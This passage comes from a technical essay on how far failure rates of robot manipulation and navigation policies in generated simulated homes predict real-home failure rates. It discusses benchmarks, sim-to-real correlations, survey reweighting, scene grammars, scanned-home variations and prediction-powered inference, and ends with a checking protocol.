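| 1 | 27.5% |
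| 2 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 19.2% |
| 4 | 8.1% |
| 5 or more | 9.3% |

A tester could count the objects in a generator's scenes in the same way and compare the results with DROID's. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time with up to three objects near the target and 40% with four or more. Its failure rate would be about 15% with DROID's frequencies, but 25% if the generator put four or more objects near half of its targets. DROID's frequencies aren't those of homes, though, because the people who recorded the demonstrations chose the places and often arranged the objects.

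### Differences between policies and combined changes

The frequencies that matter most in a home generator depend on the policy being tested. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), a policy fails 34% of LIBERO-Plus's cases with a changed starting pose and 18% of those with a changed layout. In *ΔWAM* (2026), the corresponding rates are 4% and 42%. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fails 90% of the time with a changed camera and 33% with a changed layout. Changes in object layout cause substantial failures in all three, so layout is a sensible priority for a generator.

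Training can also change which variations cause the most failures. Fei and colleagues trained one policy further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes. Its failure rate fell from 44% to 7% with a changed camera, but only from 31% to 22% with a changed layout. The test used the same kinds of variation as the extra training, so other camera changes might still cause failures.

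Policies tend to fail in the same scenes. Guru and colleagues compared three policies in 1,000 scenes and found 38 in which all three succeeded, while independent successes would have produced about 5.5. Rasouli and colleagues emphasize the differences between their policies, each of which succeeded in many scenes where others failed. But at least one of their three main policies succeeded in about 67% of scenes, compared with about 79% if successes had been independent, so all three failed together more often than independence would predict. Using a generator that makes too few of the scenes that are hard for all the policies would lead to underestimates of every policy's failure rate.

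Changes can also do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on one policy, with 2,000 attempts for each condition. Let s₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If each change removed the same proportion of successes whether or not the other was present, we would have

s₁₂ = s₁ · s₂ / s₀

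The paper's measure of interaction is negative when s₁₂, the success rate with both changes, is lower than the formula predicts, and it was consistently negative. For example, the policy succeeded 97.1% of the time in the original scenes, 77.1% with a changed layout and 85.8% with changed lighting. The formula predicts 68.1% with both changes, so the actual rate would be lower than that if the pattern held here.

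If dark rooms in real homes are cluttered more often than bright ones, a generator that draws lighting and clutter independently will produce too few dark, cluttered rooms, where this policy would do worst.

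## The same policies tested in generated homes and in the real world

The experiments with altered scenes, all run in simulation, show how much the mix of homes can change a failure rate. Checking whether a simulated rate matches the real one requires running the same policies in simulation and in the real world. Kim and colleagues, who presented MolmoSpaces at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, compared scores from its test suite, MolmoSpaces-Bench, with real trials from other groups and found close agreement on which policies are better. How well this agreement supports predictions of failure rates in real homes depends on how they chose the simulated cases and where the real trials took place.

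### How MolmoSpaces-Bench selects its cases

The benchmark has eight tasks: finding an object, picking one up, three versions of moving an object to a stated place, opening and closing fixtures such as drawers, and opening a door between rooms. Kim and colleagues recommend different interiors for different tasks. For picking and placing, they prefer ProcTHOR-type houses with extra objects from Objaverse, a large online collection of 3D models. For opening and closing drawers, cupboards and fridges, they prefer the 120 hand-designed rooms because the kitchens there have many fixtures. The roughly 2,000 cases for each of these two tasks therefore come from at most 120 rooms, only 30 of which are kitchens.

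Before using a scene, the researchers put it through four physical tests and remove objects that cause trouble.

| Physical test | What the researchers remove |
|---|---|
| Stability | Objects that keep jittering after the scene has settled for about 20 simulated seconds |
| Intersection | A loose object that collides with a fixed one, or the smaller of two loose objects that collide |
| Lifting | An object inside another one, if an upward force can't raise it by 5 centimetres |
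| Opening | Loose objects that block a door or drawer from moving through 70% of its range |

Most of these removals correct errors in the simulation. A real mug can't sink into a shelf, so a robot's failure to lift a simulated one that has shouldn't count toward its failure rate. But objects probably intersect most often on crowded surfaces, so the intersection test removes the most clutter from the most cluttered surfaces.

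The opening test is also stricter than the task. If a saucepan stops a drawer at 60% of its range, the researchers remove the saucepan, even though the robot only has to open the drawer 15% of the way.

Blocked doors are common in the scenes laid out by a language model, where only about 65% of doors passed the opening test, compared with 94% to 99% in the sets made by hand or by ProcTHOR's rules. Kim and colleagues inspected the failures and attribute most of them to the scene layout, not the physics engine. Nobody has counted how many real cupboards are blocked, so it is unknown which figure is more realistic.

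Requiring every case to be solvable makes the test fairer, but the researchers acknowledge that it may favour grippers like the one they used to check solvability. Leaving out impossible cases also lowers the estimated failure rate, as ProcTHOR's validator does by discarding houses, because people at home will sometimes ask for things the robot can't reach.

The physical tests and the solvability rule probably make the benchmark easier than homes. Balancing the cases for variety may make it harder, because a policy meets unusual objects far more often than it would in a kitchen. Balancing can also affect which policy looks better. π0.5, the successor to π0, mostly grasps objects from above and does better with mugs and bowls. CAP, a set of policies with their own gripper, prefers to grasp from the side and does better with bottles and apples. Their ranking therefore depends partly on the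 shares of mugs and bottles in the test, which the researchers chose for variety.

### Agreement with 752 real trials

For picking up objects, Kim and colleagues compared the policies' success rates in the benchmark with results from 752 real trials in RoboArena, a shared testing network. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of results fall on a rising straight line, was 0.96. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, was 0.98.

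The Spearman figure itself shows roughly how few policies could be behind it. If the two orders of seven policies differ at all and there are no ties, the highest possible value is 0.964. A value that rounds to 0.98 therefore needs at least eight policies, or seven if some tie. With so few, the Pearson correlation is uncertain. The usual method converts it to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which is 1.95 for r = 0.96 and has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. With eight policies, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99, and with twelve it would run from 0.86 to 0.99. At 0.79, the simulated scores would account for 62% of the variation in the real ones, compared with 92% at 0.96.

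The method assumes that the policies are independent draws from a larger population, but robot policies are usually related. The three π models that Kim and colleagues tested come from one company and share training data, so eight related policies provide less information than eight unrelated ones. A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies range from nearly useless to fairly good, and it is little evidence that the benchmark could distinguish two good policies that differ by three points.

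The evidence for other tasks is weaker. For opening and closing, Kim and colleagues had fewer real trials, some of them from CAP's developers, and found positive correlations with larger error bars.

### Where the RoboArena trials took place

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven universities who use the same equipment, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper on a wheeled table of adjustable height. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which one did better. The first round had seven policies and 612 comparisons. To produce a reference ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts.

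The evaluators chose the scenes, so the trials are not a sample of homes. They were encouraged to vary the scenes, but sometimes they left the robot in the same place and changed only the lighting, the camera, the objects or the tablecloth. A new tablecloth tests whether a policy can cope with an unfamiliar background. The arm doesn't drive anywhere, so the trials don't test whether a robot can get past obstacles such as a laundry basket.

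The evaluators also chose the tasks. Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can adapt the tasks to what current policies can do. This keeps the comparison informative, but it makes the average score depend on what researchers consider a suitable challenge. If they set harder tasks as the policies improve, the average could stay the same while the robots get much better at housework.

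Atreya and colleagues found that RoboArena's varied trials produced a ranking closer to the reference than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 paired comparisons were enough for a good ranking. A carefully controlled test in a few scenes can thus measure performance in those scenes precisely but misjudge it elsewhere, and any test in a handful of kitchens has the same risk.

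The ranking contains no failure rates, however. In the standard method for turning preferences into a ranking, the Bradley–Terry model, each policy i has an ability θ_i, and the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

Adding 5 to every ability changes none of these probabilities, so seven excellent policies and seven poor ones could produce exactly the same preferences. Atreya and colleagues' version adds groups of tasks with different difficulties, and estimates from the preferences how common each group is. Its ranking therefore also depends on the mix of tasks the evaluators chose.

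Kim and colleagues used the progress scores instead of the preferences. Progress scores are absolute, but they aren't success rates. A policy that always gets halfway and earns 50 each time has the same average score as one that completes the task in half its attempts and does nothing in the rest, but the first fails 100% of the time and the second 50%. The correlation of 0.96 is between success rates in simulation and average progress scores, so it can't show whether the benchmark is calibrated, meaning that its failure rates match the real ones.

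### Policies trained only in generated scenes

*MolmoB0T* (2026) is the best source for comparing success rates in generated homes and the real world. It describes robot policies trained entirely in simulation. Motion-planning programs with access to the position of every object generated 1.7 million demonstrations in about 94,000 MolmoSpaces environments, and the policies learned to imitate these demonstrations from camera images.

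The main model, MolmoBot, uses the current camera images and one earlier set. A simpler version, MolmoBot-Img, uses only the current images. MolmoBot-Pi0 has the same network design as π0 but was trained on the simulated demonstrations. The team compared these models with π0 and π0.5, which were trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data.

Each policy made 120 real attempts to put an object in or on a container, such as a banana in a basket. The attempts took place in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, at two institutions. Each policy tried ten tasks in each room, three times per task. The table gives the failure rates.

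| Room | MolmoBot | MolmoBot-Img | MolmoBot-Pi0 | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 30% | 13% | 47% | 37% | 80% |
| Workroom | 10% | 23% | 40% | 73% | 97% |
| Bedroom | 13% | 33% | 77% | 90% | 100% |
| Office | 30% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 87% |
| All four | 20.8% | 27.5% | 53.3% | 60.8% | 90.8% |

MolmoBot failed about a third as often as π0.5 overall and did better in all four rooms. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn useful skills from generated scenes alone. The results are much weaker evidence of how often either policy would fail in homes. If the four rooms were a random sample, the 95% interval for MolmoBot's failure rate would run from about 4% to 38%. For π0.5 it would run from about 21% to 100%, because its failure rate was 37% in the kitchen and 90% in the bedroom.

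Some rankings also change from room to room. π0.5 did better than MolmoBot-Pi0 in the kitchen and the office and worse in the other two rooms. Their overall order depends on giving the four rooms equal weight, which isn't based on where people would use the robot. Besides furniture, the rooms differed in their objects, containers and camera positions. The team suspects that π0.5 did better in the kitchen partly because the camera position there was close to the one in its training data.

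Four of the 40 tasks repeated an easier task with more objects lying around. MolmoBot failed in 6 of its 12 attempts at these four, compared with 19 of its 108 other attempts (18%). π0.5 also failed in 6 of 12, so the large difference between the two policies disappeared in the cluttered tasks, although 12 attempts are too few to show whether clutter was the reason. MolmoBot's six failures in the cluttered tasks were all in the kitchen, where a mug had to go into one of two bowls. It succeeded in all six cluttered attempts on the bed.

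### The right order and the wrong rates

The team also tested the policies on a similar task in simulated houses that none of the policies had trained in. For the simulated failure rates below, an attempt was a success if the object was in or on the container at any moment.

| Policy | Simulated houses | Real rooms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 88.3% | 60.8% | 27.5 points |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 55.3% | 53.3% | 2.0 points |
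| MolmoBot-Img | 37.0% | 27.5% | 9.5 points |
| MolmoBot with two earlier sets of images | 34.6% | 25.0% | 9.6 points |
| MolmoBot | 33.6% | 20.8% | 12.8 points |

The simulation ranked all five policies correctly, so the mean maximum rank violation is zero, and the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real rates is 0.93. But the simulation overestimated every policy's failure rate, by 12 percentage points on average, which is far too much error for a forecast. With only five policies, three of them closely related, the correct ranking could be partly luck.

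Subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated rates wouldn't fix this. The four policies that learned in simulation had failure rates that averaged 8.5 points higher in simulation than in the real rooms. Subtracting 8.5 points from π0.5's simulated rate would predict a real failure rate of about 80%, but its actual rate was 61%. The simulated test is probably harder for π0.5 because it was trained on images from real cameras. Further training on simulated data reduced its failure rate on this simulated task from 88.3% to 56.5%. A benchmark in generated houses can exaggerate the advantage of a policy that learned in the same type of house. MolmoBot-Pi0 beat π0.5 by 33 points in simulation but by only 7.5 points in the real rooms, a gap small enough that it could be chance.

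Differences between the two tests may explain some of the gaps. The real robot had 60 seconds per attempt and the simulated robot had 40, and the simulated test failed a robot for pushing the container too far. The objects, rooms and cameras also differed. The numbers therefore combine the distribution gap, the fidelity gap and differences in the definition of failure. Nobody can separate these effects, because the real rooms have no simulated copies and the generated houses have no real counterparts.

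Another simulated test ranked the policies in the same order as the real rooms but gave higher failure rates. The MolmoBot team adapted LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks described earlier, to the same robot arm and had it put groceries in a basket, with no other objects on the table. MolmoBot-Img failed 63% of the time in this test and 27.5% in the real rooms, MolmoBot-Pi0 96% and 53.3%, π0.5 98% and 60.8%, and π0 almost 100% and 90.8%. The instructions named products by brand or type, such as "bbq sauce", and the team thinks the test mostly measured whether a policy had seen similar packages.

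On four tasks from another benchmark, SIMPLER, π0.5 failed every time. In one of them, all the policies failed when the instruction was "put spoon on towel", but some attempts succeeded with "put the spoon on the towel". A household would count that failure against the robot, but few people would phrase a request exactly as the test does.

### Objects, design choices and doors

Several of *MolmoB0T*'s simulated tests differ in only one or two respects, so comparing them gives an idea of how much each matters. MolmoBot failed 6.5% of the time when picking up objects from a few familiar types, and 33.2% of the time with the more varied Objaverse models and a slightly shifted camera. Adding a more realistic renderer raised the rate to 36.0%, and also putting one camera in a random place brought it to 36.3%.

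The object library affected this policy's failure rate far more than the renderer did. Forecasting the failure rate in a particular home would therefore require judging which library is more like the objects in that home. The first library is probably too easy, because the policy trained on many objects of the same types. The second may be too hard, because Objaverse contains many things that few households own.

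Some versions of the same policy also compared differently in simulation and on the real robot. One version of MolmoBot-Img controlled the arm by giving the target position of each joint, and another by giving the change from its current position. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the first did much better on the real robot. Increasing the number of object types in training from 10 to 100 improved picking in simulation, but the improvement on the real robot soon stopped. The real-robot tests of object types used only 30 attempts per version, so small improvements could have gone unnoticed.

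When the number of demonstrations stayed the same, the number of generated environments in the training data made little difference to results in generated homes or in the real world. *MolmoB0T* suggests two reasons. Object shapes may matter more than the look of rooms for picking things up, and even the smallest set was fairly varied because each environment has several rooms. The result is for a fixed arm at a table, and a robot that has to drive through the house might benefit more from additional floor plans.

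The mismatch between simulated and real failure rates was clearest for the team's mobile robot. A version of MolmoBot trained only on doors failed to open 22.3% of simulated doors. On three real doors, it failed in 7 of 9 attempts (95% interval 40% to 97%). Hardware faults occurred in five of the nine attempts, including both successes. An owner would experience such faults as failures, but the simulated test didn't include them.

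The handles may also have contributed. The robot grasped the handle in all three attempts on the door with a common type of handle. The other two doors had handles on the right, which the team says are underrepresented in its training data, and the robot grasped them in only one of six attempts. The simulated test doors probably have the same shortage, because they come from the same family of houses. If so, the simulated failure rate is too low for ordinary buildings. It would be relatively easy to survey which side real doors have their handles on.

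### Copies of real scenes

Researchers can separate the fidelity gap from the distribution gap by testing a robot in a real place and in a simulated copy of it. For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a laboratory and ran nine navigation policies both there and in the simulated copy. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The policies had learned to slide along simulated walls, which let them take shortcuts that real walls prevent. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. The layout was the same throughout, so the low correlation came from the simulator, not the choice of building.

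*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to robot arms, using simulated copies of real scenes built from videos. According to Kim and colleagues, its results correlate strongly with real-world results, though it covers only tabletop tasks and reconstructs only part of each scene. The copy of a real kitchen in MolmoSpaces, which holds eight objects, could serve the same purpose.

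Such copies can show how far the simulated failure rate is from the real one in a particular scene, but not how common the scene is. Suppose a policy fails 12% of the time in the copy of a narrow kitchen, 14% in the kitchen itself and 1% in all other homes. The fidelity gap for that kitchen is two percentage points. The overall failure rate is about 1.3% if 2% of homes have such a kitchen, and 3.6% if 20% do. If the share could be anywhere in that range, the forecast would be uncertain by a factor of almost three even with a perfect copy.

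Measuring both gaps would require copying randomly chosen homes, but researchers usually copy places they can get into, such as their own laboratories and kitchens. A hundred copies of university kitchens would give a good estimate of the fidelity gap in those kitchens, but not necessarily in homes.

### Navigation in six real homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of policy in six real homes that the robot had never visited and had no map of. An end-to-end policy, a single trained network that turns camera images directly into movements, failed 23% of the time in simulation and 77% of the time in the homes. A modular system, which marks recognised objects on a map and then plans a route, failed only 10% of the time in the homes.

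The researchers attributed the end-to-end policy's poor results mainly to the difference between simulated and real images. The modular system was less exposed to this difference because its route planner uses the map rather than the images. The result suggests that one correction should not be applied to every policy, since the same simulator can be badly wrong about one design and roughly right about another. The tests also covered only six homes, too few to represent all homes.

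Training in simulation has improved since then. Kim and colleagues describe RING, a navigation policy trained entirely in simulation with randomly varied robot bodies and cameras, which works on many kinds of real robot. They tested it in MolmoSpaces-Bench on 2,000 searches across 679 generated houses. But their comparison with real trials covers only picking, opening and closing, so the correlation of 0.96 doesn't support the benchmark's navigation scores.

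## Adjusting a generator with data from real homes

A tester with data on real homes can change how much each generated house counts, or adjust the generator's settings until its output resembles the data. A tester can also scan a real home and generate variations of it, or run the robot in some real homes and use the results to correct the simulated failure rate. The effort required ranges from using only published survey totals to taking the robot into people's homes.

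### Raking to survey totals

*Raking* gives every generated house a weight so that the weighted houses match the totals in a survey. It requires only features that a tester can measure in the finished house, such as floor area, whereas reweighting ProcTHOR's recorded choices requires the probability of each choice the program made. Raking therefore also works for Infinigen Indoors and SceneSmith, whose full probabilities nobody can calculate.

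Suppose a generator has made 1,000 houses, of which 400 are small and 375 have a kitchen fully open to the living room. Surveys show that 24% of American homes are small (under 93 m²), and suppose also that 60% have an open kitchen. To correct the sizes, the tester gives each small house a weight of 240/400 = 0.6 and each large house a weight of 760/600, or about 1.27. The weights of the houses with open kitchens now add up to 408 instead of 600, so the tester raises them and lowers the others. This makes the size totals wrong again, though by less than before, so the tester repeats the two corrections until both totals are right.

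| Kind of house | Generated | After correcting sizes | After correcting kitchens | Final | Policy's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open kitchen | 100 | 60 | 88 | 103 | 2% |
| Small, closed kitchen | 300 | 180 | 122 | 137 | 10% |
| Large, open kitchen | 275 | 348 | 512 | 497 | 1% |
| Large, closed kitchen | 325 | 412 | 278 | 263 | 3% |

The policy fails in 4.5% of the houses before weighting and 2.9% after. Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, since the 1,000 weighted houses are about as informative as 780 houses from the corrected mix.

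Raking matches the survey totals but keeps the generator's relation between the features. In this example, the odds of an open kitchen are about 2.5 times as high in large homes as in small ones, both before and after raking. In reality, small homes may well be more likely to have open kitchens, because a studio flat always has its kitchen in the living space. With the same survey totals, the failure rate would be 2.0% if every small home had an open kitchen and 3.5% if none did. A survey that cross-tabulated home size and kitchen type would provide the actual relation.

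The tester also has to measure floor area as the survey does, which for the EIA's figures means counting basements and heated attached garages.

Raking cannot add homes that the generator never makes. ProcTHOR, for example, makes no houses with stairs. A tester can leave the number of storeys out of the raking, which does not correct the error, or limit the claim to single-storey homes. Raking also doesn't correct differences within a kind of house. If the generator's small houses have wider passages than real small homes, the passages will still be too wide after weighting.

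### Fitting a generator to observed scenes

A researcher can also change the probabilities inside the generator until its scenes resemble observed ones. In *Generative Modeling of Environments with Scene Grammars and Variational Inference*, Izatt and Tedrake ask how to verify that a cleaning robot tested only in simulation and the laboratory will work in every house in the world. They consider a quantitative description of the distribution of environments a critical step, and built one for each of two small scenes, a dinner table and a shelf of mugs.

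The tool is a *scene grammar*, a set of rules by which groups of objects produce smaller groups or single objects with certain probabilities. In the table grammar, a square table can have a place setting on each of its four sides, which gives 2^4 = 16 combinations, each with its own probability. A place setting can include any of eight objects (a plate, a cup, and a fork, knife and spoon on each side), which gives 2^8 = 256 combinations. The grammar also contains a typical position and a spread for each object relative to its place setting.

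Izatt and Tedrake's program starts from observed scenes, each a list of objects and their positions. The lists don't include which objects belong together, so the program first groups them provisionally, for instance by assigning a fork to one of several place settings. It then adjusts the grammar's probabilities and positions to make these arrangements more likely, and repeats both steps many times.

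The table experiment used 200 artificial scenes that the grammar had generated with known parameters, half for fitting and half for testing. The fitted grammar described the test scenes better than a simplified grammar without place settings did. It also gave unusually low scores to place settings with a spoon on the left, which never occurred in the fitting data, so it could be used to flag unfamiliar scenes. But this was an easy test, because the scenes came from the grammar being fitted and a correct fit was certain to exist.

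In a harder test, people used motion controllers to place one to six mugs on a simulated three-level shelf, producing 100 arrangements. After fitting, the grammar clustered the mugs on the shelves and placed most of them upright or upside down, as people had, but it needed a separate step to stop mugs overlapping. Izatt and Tedrake judged the match from scores and example pictures and did not compare how often particular arrangements occurred.

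A hundred scenes also provide little information about rare arrangements. If none of 100 independent scenes contains a certain arrangement, that arrangement could still occur in 3% of the population (the upper end of a 95% interval). The 100 table scenes used for fitting contain at most 400 place settings, an average of fewer than two for each of the 256 combinations. A grammar for a whole home would have far more combinations and need many more scenes.

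Izatt and Tedrake had to write the grammar by hand, and they consider the method best for fine-tuning a model that is already nearly right. The method performed poorly on a cluttered dish bin because the program could not reliably find the centres of the piles. Household robots are likely to encounter such bins more often than perfectly laid tables.

In *Capturing Distributions over Worlds for Robotics with Spatial Scene Grammars*, Izatt (2022) developed better ways of guessing the groups and fitting the probabilities, but still calls describing this distribution an open and difficult problem. According to the project's web page, some of the data came from labmates who assembled "realistic" scenes with a motion-control device. A grammar fitted to such scenes describes how members of one laboratory think a shelf should look. The method also needs a complete list of the objects in each scene,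 whereas the available data are usually just images, according to the same page.

### Fitting from images alone

*Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) fits a generator to ordinary photographs, though of streets rather than homes. A hand-written grammar produces a road with cars, buildings and trees, and a neural network then moves and rotates the objects. The researchers train the network to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy between rendered and real images, the kind of distance that Khanna and colleagues used to compare generated homes with scans. They also tried a second stage that tunes the scenes so that a car detector trained on them does better on 100 labelled photographs.

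In a controlled test, Kar and colleagues made the target images by rotating handwritten digits 90 degrees. A classifier trained on the original digits identified 14.8% of the rotated ones correctly, while one trained on the adjusted digits identified 99.5%. The method can therefore recover a simple, known difference. The improvement was much smaller on real photographs from Karlsruhe. The detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that missed cars and false alarms both lower, rose from 63.7 to 66.7 on easy cases and from 62.2 to 66.2 on hard ones.

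Matching images can also produce scenes that are wrong in three dimensions. When the starting scene had too many cars, the network sometimes put two in the same place, so that only one was visible. The image looked right, but a robot in that scene would collide with things that cannot exist. Fitting a home generator this way could hide surplus chairs inside a wardrobe.

*Meta-Sim* could move cars but not change how many a scene contained. In *Meta-Sim2*, Devaranjan, Kar and Fidler (2020) also fitted the number of objects. Their network chooses the grammar's rules one at a time. Each finished scene gets a better score if its image resembles the real images and a worse one if the generator already makes many like it, and the network learns from these scores by trial and error. They report recovering the distribution of cars in a real driving dataset almost exactly, without using labels to fit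 it. They could check this only for cars, because the dataset had no labels for other objects.

A home generator would be harder to fit to photographs. A picture of a kitchen doesn't show the inside of the cupboards or the rest of the home, and most available pictures probably show tidy homes. Rendering errors could also distort the fit. For example, if the simulator makes rooms too dark, adding windows would make the images more like the photographs but the houses less like real ones.

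Some systems tune a simulator to improve a robot's training rather than to copy reality. *Active Generative Simulation* (2026) presents one that learns which simulated demonstrations to generate so that a robot trained on them and real data performs better. It beat training on real data alone and generating demonstrations uniformly. But the best mix for training may contain a much larger share of difficult kitchens than exists in real homes, so it would make a poor base distribution. The system can also adjust only the factors its user exposes. In the real-world experiments, the user did not expose background or lighting, and both stayed mismatched. Fitting a home generator to data has the same limit, since data alone cannot add a feature the generator has no rule for.

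### Variations of one scanned home

Phone2Proc, from the Allen Institute for AI, takes its floor plan from a scan of a real home. A person walks through the home with an iPhone or iPad for up to ten minutes, and an app records the walls, doors and windows, and the position and size of large objects of 16 types, such as sofas and fridges. A program based on ProcTHOR then rebuilds the walls, replaces each recorded object with a randomly chosen model of the same type and roughly the same dimensions, and adds small objects on the furniture. It also scatters boxes, pillows and plants on the floor, which ProcTHOR doesn't do, and varies the lighting and materials. Making 1,000 versions of the home takes about an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

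Phone2Proc took a policy that had learned to find objects in ProcTHOR's houses and trained it further in 1,000 generated variations of a real place, making a separate policy for each of five places. The comparison policy had its further training in ordinary ProcTHOR houses. In every place, both kinds of policy had to find five objects from three starting points each. The policies trained for a specific place succeeded in 70.7% of attempts (53 of 75), and the comparison policy succeeded in 34.7% (26 of 75).

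That difference is much too large to be chance. The team also reports that the special training multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, but the counts give a factor of about 4.5, from 26:49 to 53:22. The published coefficient of 0.33 looks more like a rise of 33 percentage points in the success rate.

One of the five places was a test apartment that already had a detailed digital copy, which had taken five days to model. A policy trained only in that copy never failed there, but it failed in 4 of 15 attempts (27%) in the real apartment. Phone2Proc's policy did as well as that one in the real apartment, after a scan that took minutes.

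The two policies differed once the team disturbed the apartment. The policy trained in the exact copy failed when the team moved objects 1.5 metres, apparently because it had memorised where everything was. It also failed when they added clutter or had people walk about. Phone2Proc's policy coped with all the disturbances, though most of these tests were single attempts. People move their things every day, and a test in one fixed copy of a home misses this.

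Variations of one home can support claims only about that home. The team's 29% failure rate is an average over five policies, each prepared for a different place, including a conference room and a cafeteria. It does not measure how the six-room apartment's policy would do next door. A claim about one home is the useful kind for a household that has bought a robot and wants to know whether it will work in their flat.

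Even for the scanned six-room apartment, the frequencies come partly from ProcTHOR, because the scan recorded only 57 of the 189 objects and the generator's rules determine the smaller ones. If a family always leaves a pram in the hall, they would have to tell the tester.

To extend the claim to homes in general, a tester has to scan a random sample of homes, generate variations of each and average over the homes. A tester who made 1,000 variations of each of 30 homes would have 30,000 simulated houses, but the sample would still be 30 real homes.

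### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

A tester can also measure the simulator's errors in a few real trials and subtract them from its estimates, without changing the simulated houses as scanning and fitting do. *Prediction-powered inference* is a general statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many predictions that are easy to produce. For example, astronomers can use it when people have classified a few hundred galaxies by eye and a computer program has classified the rest. They use the human classifications to measure how often the program errs, then correct the estimate for the whole collection.

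Badithela and colleagues adapted the method to robots and call their version SureSim. The tester first draws a large number of real set-ups at random from the target population and makes a simulated copy of each. The policy then runs in all the copies, and the tester picks some of the set-ups at random for real trials as well. If n set-ups have both kinds of trial and another N have only the simulated kind, the estimated failure rate is

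estimate = (1/N) · Σ S_i + (1/n) · Σ (Y_j − S_j)

S is 1 if the policy failed in the simulated copy and 0 otherwise, and Y is defined the same way for the real trial. The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second, the *rectifier*, is the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired trials. SureSim's main version pools all the simulated results in the first term, which makes little difference when N is large.

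Suppose a policy fails in 8 of 50 real trials, in 5 of the 50 simulated copies, and in 10% of a very large number of other copies. The rectifier is (8 − 5)/50 = 6%, so the estimate is 10% + 6% = 16%.

This estimate equals the failure rate in the 50 real trials alone because the simulated rate was 10% both in the paired copies and in the others. If the policy had failed in 14% of the other copies, the estimate would have been 20%. The higher rate would suggest that the 50 paired set-ups were easier than average, and the formula corrects for that.

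When the estimate stays at 16%, the simulated trials may still narrow its margin of error if they fail in the same set-ups as the real ones. The real trials alone have a standard error of 5.2 percentage points.

| Simulated failures that coincide with a real failure | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3.4 points |
| 4 of 5 | 4.4 points |
| 3 of 5 | 5.2 points |
| 0 of 5 | 7.2 points |

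A simulator can have the right overall failure rate and still make the estimate worse if its failures occur in the wrong places.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. Each trial received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.75 for a real grasp followed by a failed release. They tested two policies: one that had learned only to move a tomato and was tested on other objects, and π0 after extra training on seven objects. They compared SureSim's 90% confidence intervals with those from real trials alone, using 60 paired evaluations each time.

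| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The savings are useful but modest. Based on the variances alone, 60 paired evaluations of the tomato policy should have been worth about 116 real ones, a saving of nearly half. The measured saving was smaller, probably because an interval that is valid for small samples has to allow for rare large errors, and the differences can range from −1 to 1 while the scores range only from 0 to 1. Adding more simulations doesn't remove this limit. The intervals stopped shrinking after about 5,000 simulated runs in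 a check that used up to 50,000.

Simulation did not help in the last case. π0 nearly always succeeded, so its real scores hardly varied, and the small variations were unrelated to those in simulation. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores. A policy reliable enough to sell would be more like this one than like the tomato policy, so SureSim would probably help less with the policies for which a company most needs it.

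### Why generated houses break the formula

The formula works only if the paired set-ups and the simulated-only ones come from the same target distribution. Houses from a generator do not meet this condition unless the tester has matched them to a sample of real homes.

In the example used earlier to define the two gaps, a policy fails in 1% of generated houses, 2.2% of simulated copies of real homes and 3% of the homes themselves. If the tester runs paired trials in real homes and their copies, the rectifier is 3% − 2.2% = 0.8 percentage points. Adding it to the rate in the generated houses gives 1.8%, well short of the true 3%, because the rectifier corrects the fidelity gap but not the distribution gap of 1.2 points. More paired trials or more generated houses would only narrow the interval around 1.8%.

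SureSim's experiments met the condition only approximately. The paired trials used the 120 real objects, but the additional simulations used about 2,100 models from RoboCasa's library, after the team had removed types and shapes with no real counterpart. With four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the additional ones, so the formula lowers the estimate of π0's real score from 0.825 to about 0.777. This correction is right if the paired objects were easier by chance, but it makes the estimate less accurate if RoboCasa's library contains harder objects than the real collection.

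A tester could meet the condition by scanning a random sample of homes and taking the robot to a random subset of them. The tester could also use Phone2Proc's method to generate several variations of each scanned home, as long as they applied it in the same way to homes the robot visited and homes it did not. With this design, most of the homes would need only a phone scan.

### A protocol for checking a generator

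Someone who wants to use a generator's failure rate as a forecast could check it as follows.

1. Write down the population of homes, the task, the definition of failure and the largest failure rate that would be acceptable. Fix the versions of the policy and the generator.
2. Draw addresses at random from a list that covers the population, and ask the households to take part. Record how many refuse.
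3. In each home, make a phone scan and measure a list of features chosen in advance, such as the floor area, the steps, the narrowest gap on the robot's route, the side on which each door has its handle, and the number of objects on the floor and the worktop. Visit at times when the household would want to use the robot.
4. Set a random half of the homes aside. Use the other half to rake the generator's houses or fit its probabilities.
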